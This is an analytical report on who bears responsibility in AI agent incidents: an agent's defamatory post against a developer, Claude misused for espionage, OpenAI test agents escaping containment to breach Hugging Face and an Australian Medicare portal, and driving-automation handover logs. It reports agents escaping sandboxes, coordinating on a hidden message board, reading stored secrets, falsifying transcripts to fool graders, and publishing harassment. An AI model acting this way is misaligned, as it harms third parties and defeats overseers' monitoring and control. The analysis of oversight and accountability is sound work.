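Shambaugh splits the first explanation by who wrote the provocative lines in SOUL.md. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human author, but other lines read like a model's work, and OpenClaw's default file says the agent may update it. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added. A dated version history might have answered this. Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version.

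Records on the operator's machine could have narrowed the question much further. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, reports that OpenClaw's session files often let an investigator trace the user's request through the model's reasoning to each tool call. The study sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent initiated itself and those that remain indeterminate. On the operator's account, the attack would fall between derived and self-initiated. The study adds that even a complete set of inputs can't guarantee a unique explanation, because a language model may respond differently to the same input.

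Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond GitHub's. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did, so even a court order to one of them would have recovered only part of the run. Shambaugh asked that the agent's GitHub account stay online as evidence, but it has since gone inactive. The best record of what the operator typed is still the operator's own summary.

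### Responsibility on either explanation

Shambaugh holds operators responsible for their agents' behaviour and thinks that whether this operator ordered the attack matters less than many readers assumed. If someone ordered it, that person used the agent as a cheap, almost untraceable tool for harassment. If nobody did, the operator released and barely monitored software that attacked a person who stood in its way. He wants laws that make operators liable and agents traceable to them.

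One reader objected in the comments that it matters a great deal who did it, because users can pass off their own bad behaviour as a machine's error. The reader is right that this affects the degree of blame, since ordering an attack on someone is worse than failing to foresee one, and courts often treat deliberate harm more severely than carelessness. But Shambaugh's argument can survive the objection, because the operator bears some responsibility in either case.

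The strongest reason to hold the operator responsible is what happened after publication. By the operator's own account, the agent reported that people were reacting badly, and the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The attack stayed up even after the agent had apologised, and the operator kept the agent running for six days. This was a missed intervention, because the operator knew about the complaints and could have taken down the post or switched off the agent. That makes the operator partly responsible for how long the attack stayed online, whoever had the idea for it, but it doesn't explain why the attack appeared.

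The agent's account also posted a comment against blaming the operator. According to the comment, the guidance came only after the incident, and an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The second claim is wrong, since the operator could have required approval before each post. Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment at all, because the agent also claims in it to have deployed itself.

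In practice, it is hard to hold the operator to account because nobody knows whom to question. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which applies only "if" the experiment had harmed him. An anonymous operator can choose which questions to answer, and this one did not explain the six days.

### Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002

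Anthropic could see much more of its case than Shambaugh could of his. In mid-September 2025, it detected a spying campaign in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort.

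Anthropic's evidence is the tempo of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At the peak, the attackers' system made thousands of requests, often several per second. The summary on Anthropic's website first claimed thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected it a day later. The corrected rate is much lower but still too fast for a person typing. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote as text, which Anthropic reads as a sign that the model was analysing stolen material itself instead of explaining it to someone.

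As on Moltbook, speed is stronger evidence against human typing than against human planning. The attackers had built a framework around Claude, and the framework's ordinary program code tracked progress, moved the work from one phase to the next and combined the results. Someone had designed that sequence in advance. Such a program would probably send requests at a high rate whether the model was making real choices or filling in small steps of a fixed plan. Anthropic says the model adapted to what it found, which supports the first possibility, but the published report includes no logs or technical data that outsiders could use to check this.

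The report also doesn't explain how Anthropic counted the 80 to 90%. Anthropic saw only the attackers' use of Claude, so it could not observe the work they did elsewhere, and there was probably a fair amount of it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, and the report notes that the attackers had to validate its claims carefully. If they did that checking outside Claude, the estimate leaves it out, and it may also leave out the time they spent building the framework.

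The estimate could also err in the other direction, by counting automatic messages as human decisions. A message approving the next phase looks much the same to Anthropic whether a person typed it or the attackers' software sent it, and the report doesn't describe how Anthropic told them apart.

### Share of the steps and control of the key decisions

According to Anthropic, people were needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". They chose the targets. They also decided when to go from surveying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In two worked examples, Anthropic sets hours of work by Claude beside minutes of review by a person. The human share depends heavily on what one counts:

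| What is counted | People's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 10–20% | Anthropic's estimate, by an unstated method |
| Working time | About 1–14% | 2 to 10 minutes beside 1 to 4 hours, and 5 to 20 minutes beside 2 to 6 hours |
| Individual steps | Well under 1% | Four to six decisions among thousands of requests |
| Choice of targets and the approvals described | All of them | Anthropic's description of each phase |

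None of these figures is wrong, but the first three measure how much labour the attackers saved. The last row matters most for responsibility. If a person had refused to approve a break-in, it presumably would not have happened, so the approval passes the but-for test however little time it took. Thousands of Claude's steps may fail that test, because Claude could have skipped most of them and still found a way in. People also controlled what Claude knew. They told it that it was helping with legitimate security testing, so it made many of its choices on a false premise.

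The attackers picked the victims and kept the power to stop at each main stage, so "80 to 90% AI" does not mean they were only 10 to 20% responsible. A person can command an operation while leaving most of its steps to others.

Timing might help locate such decisions when nobody has logged them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, uses timing as one of its signals and predicts that human-directed AI will have a hybrid tempo, in which the operator issues a command, waits for the result and issues the next. In a campaign like GTG-1002's, one would look for hours of rapid activity followed by a pause and then a new kind of work. The operator might have given an approval during the pause, but could also have been asleep, or a program could have been waiting for a slow server. Logs that record approvals directly, as coding agents' permission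 logs do, would make this guesswork unnecessary.

MJ Rathbun's operator also did very little of the work, sending only a few replies of five to ten words by the operator's account. The two cases might look much alike if measured in steps or minutes. But the spies reviewed Claude's findings before each major escalation, while MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask. The spies are therefore responsible for specific decisions to go ahead. If the operator's account is true, the operator is responsible mainly for setting things up so that no such decision would be needed.

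## What OpenAI staff knew during two agent incidents

Shambaugh and Anthropic had to infer human decisions from an agent's activity because other people held the logs. OpenAI did not have this problem when its own agents broke into another company in July 2026, because it had started the runs, employed the people who monitored them and kept the records. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the agents' steps to the minute but has only a few sentences on what staff had noticed beforehand. In an earlier incident, one of its agents got into an Australian government website, and OpenAI later had to explain this to the agency concerned, the public and a parliamentary committee.

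### Human input before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

The July incident began during ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, exchanged findings on an improvised message board and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

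The table lists what OpenAI's report includes about people. The last column shows whether each item also appears in the report's closing list of "key technical events". "The service" is an internal store of software packages that the agents had permission to use.

| Date (2026) | What people saw or did | In OpenAI's event list? |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | No |
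| 27 June | After an alert, responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | No |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has gained administrator access to the service, and OpenAI takes it offline | Yes, without the shutdown |
| 6 July | Staff bring a rebuilt service online | Yes |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | No |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI notices | Agents' steps only |
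| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | No |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected its data | No |
| 19 July | After another alert, responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | Yes |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | No |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | No |

The event list has dozens of entries, starting on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the service. The only human actions it records before the intrusion are opening a security incident on 5 July and rebuilding the service, both of which were repairs. The body of the report includes the late-May observation, the advice of 27 June and the restart, so OpenAI did not conceal them, and a list of technical events need not cover staff decisions. But a timeline of the incident copied from this list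 would show the agents' steps in detail and omit every occasion when staff let them continue.

### How the start date changes the account

OpenAI's introduction starts its account on 8 July, when agents regained internet access after the repair. A timeline that starts then includes no human decision before the break-in. The first OpenAI employee to appear in it is whoever wrote to Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July. A reader would probably conclude that the agents had surprised everyone, and would ask how to build stronger barriers.

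A timeline that starts in May has the same agent steps, but it also includes at least three points at which staff could have chosen differently. Readers would also ask why people who had seen warnings did not act on them.

| The timeline starts | Human decisions it includes before 11 July |
|---|---|
| 8 July | None |
| 7 July | The restart |
| 26 June | The advice not to stop, the shutdown and the restart |
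| Late May | All of these, and the response to the first observation |
| Before May | Also the choice of tasks, safeguards and working limits, mostly without dates |

A timeline could reasonably start in July if it only has to explain how the agents got out on 8 July. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and the agents then found a flaw that nobody had known of. The May activity also took place in other workloads, and OpenAI has no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts that month was connected to the later break-in. But the earlier events matter a great deal for judging whether staff had reason to expect that agents would try again. By 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, communicate with each other and take over the service.

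A timeline that starts before May would include earlier decisions that shaped the agents' behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and found that agents given more time were more likely to join the board. In training, some agents had received rewards after exploiting their environment in ways nobody intended. OpenAI doesn't say who chose the tasks, the reasoning limits and the reward system, or when.

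The earlier decisions to build the research model and to test hacking at all also pass the but-for test, but they are little help in judging fault because nobody could have predicted this intrusion from them. Late May is a better starting point for judging what staff should have done, since it is the earliest time at which OpenAI reports that anyone there saw the behaviour. The design decisions belong in the timeline as background, with dates if OpenAI ever supplies them.

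A long timeline can also be unfair if it leaves out false alarms. OpenAI does not say how many other alerts its staff handled in those six weeks, so it is hard to tell whether the 27 June alert stood out or looked like many others.

### What staff knew and could have done

OpenAI's account of late May is a single sentence, which states that one team saw some instances of internet access. It doesn't name the team, give the exact day or mention any response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew then that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. This goes beyond the evidence, because the team may not have known how the agents got out or that other agents were doing the same.

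It is just as unclear what the team could have done. If the experiment was its own, the team could presumably have stopped it. If the experiment was someone else's, the team may only have been able to report the activity, and OpenAI does not say whether it did. The agents' activity continued through June, so the team may have missed a chance to intervene when it observed the activity in May.

The case is stronger for 27 June. Responders had worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff gave advice about stopping the run, so that must have been an option. But the responders seem to have known less than a reader of the full timeline does. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the evening before, and OpenAI mentions responders finding evidence of this only on 5 July. The alert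 was for scanning inside the network, which might look routine during a hacking test. The message board is harder to dismiss, because the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other.

It is not public who received the advice, or whether on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause or end a run. This suggests that the earlier rules were unclear or missing. If so, the managers who should have written clear rules are partly responsible for the advice.

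By the restart, OpenAI knew much more. Its responders had found the takeover of the service, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the responders had identified. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Yet the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This could mean that nobody had told the leaders about the board, or that somebody had and they did not see why it mattered.

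In either case, the responders who found the board on 27 June may have had no say in the restart, and whoever approved the restart may not have known about the board. A missed intervention requires both information and the power to act on it. It is possible that no single person had both, although the company as a whole did. An entry reading "OpenAI knew" would blame people who had never heard of the board. If the timeline listed only individuals, each of them might have a good excuse, and the timeline would omit the company's failure to pass on the information. The entry for 7 July should therefore state who approved the restart and which earlier findings that person had received.

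### Whether an earlier stop would have prevented the intrusion

OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its headline, The Next Web turns this into a claim that the signals could have prevented the breach, which is harder to show.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched from 7 July onwards, not from the run that staff could have stopped on 27 June. OpenAI did stop the activity on 5 July, and the intrusion still followed. An earlier stop would probably have made a difference only if it had led someone senior to learn about the message board and take it seriously. The restart is more clearly a but-for cause of the attack, because without it the attacking agents would not have been running that week. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

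According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July used a model that had trained while the first board and internet access were available. Halting the training in May might also have made the model less inclined to look for such channels. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during the run. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has trained the same model without the board for comparison.

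OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since deployed, which examines agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been useful, but someone would still have had to act on the page. On 27 June, people who received an alert found its source but let the run continue.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents that had broken into OpenAI's infrastructure read 956 stored secrets. It is unknown when anyone first opened the alert, so the five-and-a-half-hour delay could reflect slow attention, careful investigation or both. OpenAI is now developing a way to end evaluations automatically if staff do not answer a page quickly. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine contrasts OpenAI's incidents with one at the UK's AI Security Institute, where monitoring detected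 unusual data leaving a test system and staff contained the incident within an hour. The comparison is loose because the institute's incident was different and perhaps much simpler.

Even after the alert, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The two companies were in contact about the intrusion on 17 July, but as far as the published account shows, neither realised who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Within a day, the companies compared their evidence and confirmed that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

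### Who controlled the evidence

All public information about what staff knew comes from OpenAI. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it has not published their work. It is still reviewing its procedures for responding to such incidents, separately from the technical report.

An independent review examined the agents' behaviour rather than what staff knew. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 of which joined the attack. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages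 and files.

The review can't confirm what staff knew, because of its terms:

- OpenAI limited the dates to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May observation and the discovery on 19 July.
- Almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, so the researchers saw little of the period around the advice of 27 June.
- OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies were out of scope.
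- The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited the researchers to thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from redactions it marks in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. That assurance is useful for understanding the agents. For understanding what the staff knew, redaction was a smaller problem than scope, because the researchers had no mandate to ask the on-call staff why they gave their advice.

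METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It says in a footnote that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, which shows why a review that depends on a company's invitation is weaker evidence than one the company could not refuse.

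The record of the agents' steps is also flawed. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were small and apparently meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record. An investigator would still want a second source for any single step, such as a server log that the agent could not alter.

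Critics complained that OpenAI's report contains almost nothing of its employees' reasoning. In METR's review, outsiders can read an agent's private excitement at finding the message board in its own words, but the advice of 27 June is available only as a one-sentence summary. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the prompt researchers gave the agents is also missing. Without it, outsiders can't check how clearly the instructions set out what was off limits. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish traces that include both what engineers asked for and what the agents did.

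Publishing traces would help clarify the prompt but not the advice, which staff probably gave in a call, a chat or an incident ticket. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep such messages private. It faces legal investigations, and an on-call employee could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for rules that others had failed to write. But the summary doesn't protect that employee very well, because it attributes the advice to on-call staff and omits what their managers had told them to treat as an emergency.

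Investigators with legal powers may learn more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Staff messages from May to July could show who told whom about the board, if OpenAI kept them.

### From access to announcement in the Medicare case

After the July incident, OpenAI searched the records of its past agent runs for similar behaviour. It found that on 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicine had gained unauthorised access to an Australian website. The site belongs to the agency Services Australia and offers statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained both public and non-public files.

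A senator's request later brought almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages into the open. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct how the news travelled:

| From | To | Time taken | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, 18 June | OpenAI's internal note, by 12 August | Up to 8 weeks | OpenAI or Services Australia, by noticing |
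| Internal note | OpenAI's email to the agency, 10 September | At least 4 weeks | OpenAI |
| Email | The agency's staff see it, 11 September | 35½ hours | The agency, or OpenAI by using another channel |
| Email seen | Portal offline, 15 September | 4 days | The agency |
| Portal offline | Prime Minister's office told, 19 September | 4 days | The agency and its minister's office |
| Prime Minister's office told | Public told, 24 September | 5 days | The government |

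Here too, the start date affects which delays the timeline shows. If it starts with OpenAI's email, it mostly shows how slowly Australian officials acted, since they took nine days to inform the Prime Minister's office. Starting in June also includes the preceding twelve weeks. For at least four of those weeks, OpenAI knew about the access and the agency didn't.

The flaw in the portal remained during that month, and anyone else who found it could have used it until the agency took the site offline. Hugging Face was better placed, since it had detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did and heard from OpenAI on the day the link became clear. Services Australia had noticed nothing, so it depended on OpenAI to tell it.

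### What the agency, the public and Parliament asked

OpenAI explained the incident to the agency, which needed to secure a server; to the public, who wanted to know about their health records; and to Parliament, which was mainly interested in the delay.

| Who asked | Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency | What did the agent do, and does it still have access? | It read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence of continuing access. |
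| The public | Did it see anyone's health records? | OpenAI found no evidence that it had. The agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. |
| Parliament | Why did the notice take so long? | OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first. |
| Parliament | Why did OpenAI not contact ministers? | Staff thought of it as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. |
| Parliament | Would Australia have found the breach without the email? | It might not have. |

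Services Australia was in the best position to check OpenAI's account. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency also had its own penetration testers confirm the flaw and searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described. In a note prepared for the minister on 18 September, officials described the incident as "low impact" and reported no evidence of access to patient records, but the search was still unfinished.

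The public had to wait longer for information and had no way to check it. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent, so the affected agency also helped decide when people would hear of it. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he described an agent that "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI told Information Age that its models "took actions we did not intend". Neither description identifies who set the agent's task or whether anyone was monitoring the run. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and set up an Australian task force meant to prevent future attacks.

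Parliament's committee on AI held its hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon opened with an apology. He said that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information is incomplete, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

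Kwon's explanation for the delay is plausible, because a hasty warning can be wrong and cause alarm. But it doesn't explain why learning more should have taken at least four weeks, or why OpenAI could not meanwhile ask for help from the agency, whose logs were an obvious place to find the missing facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as also telling the committee that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation". That is a reason for the decision, but he did not identify the people, so his answer doesn't show who made it or whether anyone had argued for telling Australia sooner.

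Some of his other answers were about the future, and outsiders can test those more easily. He said OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, with an alarm if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. It is also reviewing agent activity back to November 2025. It had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is only one prompt notice, but it is better evidence of a changed practice than a promise, because it is dated and the state can confirm it.

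### Findings since the hearing

On 10 November, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted all of them. It has not released the review itself. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review makes clear that Australia's cybersecurity protections are really good, but nobody outside the government can check this. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on a small blog, lists Services Australia among the bodies that carried out the review. If that is right, the agency helped to assess its own response, much as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face intrusion.

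The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says companies will have to report breaches, but Bot Mutiny quotes a recommendation that the government only "consider" mandatory reporting. Albanese described reporting as mandatory, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and both said they would welcome a legal duty.

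There has been no finding of criminal or civil liability. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, says the Australian Federal Police have not opened an investigation because nobody formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. So far, OpenAI has had to answer questions in public and apologise, but has not had to pay a penalty.

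The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. This would make the human side of a timeline much more important, because a court considering something like the Hugging Face intrusion would need to know what staff had seen by 7 July and what they did about it. Prosecutors could use the agents' trace to establish the harm, but they would need records of the alerts, the advice and the approval of the restart to argue that OpenAI's steps were not reasonable. Companies would then have a stronger reason to record warnings carefully if they had acted on them, and a reason to keep vague records if they had not. HeadTopics reports that companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties, which might make them less tempted to keep vague records.

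The government documents tabled on 23 November include a text message sent on 19 September, in which a representative of the minister's office suggested that Services Australia contact the AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Parliament can see from this message who raised the question of notification, when and why. No comparable message from OpenAI has become public for the weeks between 12 August and 10 September, when its staff knew about the breach but had not yet told the agency.

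## Handover records and a jury verdict in automated driving

OpenAI chose what to record about its staff and how much to publish, but carmakers have less choice. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car that can drive itself in a motorway lane must record when control passes between the driver and the system. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a fatal crash in 2019, had to weigh a similar but more detailed record, although the regulation did not cover that car. The data showed fairly clearly what the driver did, but the two sides still disagreed about who was at fault.

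### The events a car must store

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. While the system is active, it performs the driving task, but the driver can override it at any time. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, it carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can include stopping the car.

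Each car must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023 requires it to store these events:

| Type of event | What the DSSAD stores |
|---|---|
| The system takes control | Activation |
| The driver takes control back | Deactivation, and whether the driver used the off switch, steered, or pressed the accelerator or brake while holding the wheel |
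| The system asks the driver to take over | Transition demand, and its reason: a planned event (such as a motorway exit), an unplanned event (such as roadworks), an unavailable driver, an absent or unbuckled driver, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
| The system limits the driver's control | Reduction or suppression of the driver's input |
| Danger | Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, a detected collision, a signal that triggers the crash recorder |
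| Faults | Severe failure of the system or the vehicle |
| Lane changes | Start, end or abortion of a lane change, start and end of an intentional lane crossing |

Cars need to keep records of when lane changes and crossings start and end only if these moments come shortly before certain other events, such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page in a database of vehicle rules, describes a later proposal to tie the entry for an aborted lane change to the crossing itself rather than the whole procedure around it.

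The list is more useful than a plain on/off record because it includes reasons, which distinguish between two actions that people would ordinarily call overrides. If the driver presses the accelerator while holding the wheel, the system switches off and the driver has control immediately. Pressing it without holding the wheel makes the system issue a transition demand, which does not give the driver control immediately.

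The list can also show a missed intervention, which most software logs cannot. Suppose the DSSAD records a transition demand for roadworks at 14:05:10, a minimum risk manoeuvre at 14:05:22 and no failure in between. An investigator can infer that the driver was asked to take over and did not, because the regulation specifies what the system does when nobody responds. The entries do not show whether the driver was asleep, ill or looking at a phone.

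### Timing, gaps and the separate crash recorder

Every entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and the clock must be accurate to within one second. If several entries have the same time, the record must show their order. The sequence of events within one car should therefore be reliable, but comparing its recorded times with those from a roadside camera or another car is less reliable. At 130 km/h, a one-second error corresponds to 36 metres of travel.

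When the memory is full, the DSSAD overwrites its oldest entries. A note in the regulation mentions a possible minimum of 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation and explain how to read them through the car's standard diagnostic port. The data must survive a crash of a set severity and remain readable without the main power supply. National law determines who may access them.

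The required entries do not include speed, location, camera images, the objects that the car detected, the driver's identity or warnings short of a transition demand. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the DSSAD's main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. People may also use the data to settle liability.

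A crash recorder, or event data recorder, stores measurements such as speed and braking around a crash, while the DSSAD records handovers even on journeys without a crash. In a car with both, investigators must be able to retrieve the DSSAD entries from the 30 seconds before the crash recorder's trigger alongside the crash data. If there are no entries from that period, they must at least be able to retrieve the last activation or deactivation since the car was switched on. If national law requires dates and times to be removed from this combined record, each entry gives its time relative to the trigger instead.

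In June 2026, the UN adopted Regulation No. 185, a broader regulation on automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that it also requires a data storage system. A GlobalAutoRegs page describes a proposed change to the draft that would require images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. Images would fill one of the largest gaps in the older list, but this window would still miss much of what mattered in the Florida case.

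### The last 75 seconds on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in the Florida Keys. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

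McGee was using Autopilot, which in that car combined steering assistance with cruise control that adjusted to traffic. It was a driver assistance system, so McGee had to supervise it throughout. The timings below come from Tesla's motion (2025) asking the judge to overturn the verdict. The motion is one party's account, though much of it rests on data from the car.

| Time before impact | What happened |
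|---|---|
| Earlier drives | Autopilot repeatedly locks McGee out for not keeping his hands on the wheel |
| Last 75 seconds | The car gives one audible alert to hold the wheel and four visual warnings, one of them that cruise control will not brake while he is pressing the accelerator |
| At least the last 20 seconds | McGee presses the accelerator, and the car detects a hand on the wheel |
| Time not stated | He drops the phone and feels around for it |
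| Before impact | The car detects the parked Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot brake or steer |
| Impact | The car has passed the stop sign without braking |

Tesla puts the distance covered in those 20 seconds at over a third of a mile, which works out at more than 60 mph.

Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) noted that the parties disagreed about which features remained active once McGee pressed the accelerator, in particular speed control and automatic emergency braking. Cruise control would have resumed at its set speed if he had lifted his foot. Under Regulation No. 157, pressing the accelerator with a hand on the wheel switches off the whole system, but an Autopilot driver could override one part and leave others running. A single "driver override" entry would therefore not have shown who or what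 was controlling the car.

### How the plaintiffs got the car's data

In a separate order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes the data that the plaintiffs wanted, a "snapshot" compiled by the car's computer. Tesla can use it to produce a video of what the car's systems were detecting and commanding. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied* (2025), a strongly worded account of the trial evidence, reports that the car uploaded its snapshot to Tesla about three minutes after the crash and then deleted the local copy. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' accident reconstruction expert, had to look for traces of the deleted copy in the Autopilot computer.

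Tesla produced the snapshot only after a hacker had recovered it for the plaintiffs, according to The Spokesman-Review. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and said it had been unable to find the file. Electrek considers Tesla's conduct years of deception. But according to Tesla's motion, the judge had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found that the plaintiffs suffered no prejudice. Tesla's summary of this favourable ruling needs checking, though it cites the page.

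The dispute also affected the trial. In its motion, Tesla complains that the judge ruled the data handling irrelevant to punitive damages, yet allowed the plaintiffs to argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, told the press afterwards that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not a juror, so her account is weak evidence of the jury's reasons, but missing data could plausibly make jurors suspicious of the company that had held it.

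The access rules in Regulation No. 157 would avoid part of this problem, since an investigator could read the DSSAD through a standard port. The plaintiffs still would not have obtained the snapshot under those rules, because it contained far more than the regulation requires.

### The same entries in opposite arguments

The plaintiffs brought strict liability claims, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, lists three alleged design defects, in the monitoring of drivers, the choice of roads and the response to obstacles. The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla's usual strategy was to blame the driver. That strategy had worked in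 an earlier trial, where the driver had been drinking, but the victims in this case were bystanders.

Each side could build its case on largely the same facts:

| Fact | Tesla's argument | The plaintiffs' argument |
|---|---|---|
| McGee pressed the accelerator | He had overridden the cruise control and was driving the car | The car should have braked anyway |
| He had a hand on the wheel | By holding it, he signalled that he was in control | Checking for hands does not ensure attention, and a camera would have been better |
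| The car alerted him | He ignored clear warnings | The warnings did not keep him attentive |
| Autopilot had locked him out before | No monitoring can stop every reckless driver | A driver could re-engage it at once by shifting into park and back into drive |
| The car detected the Tahoe | Braking for objects outside the lane would cause dangerous false alarms | The car detected an obstacle and neither warned nor braked |
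| Autopilot worked on this road | Drivers should decide where to use it | Tesla designed it for divided highways and should have blocked it elsewhere |

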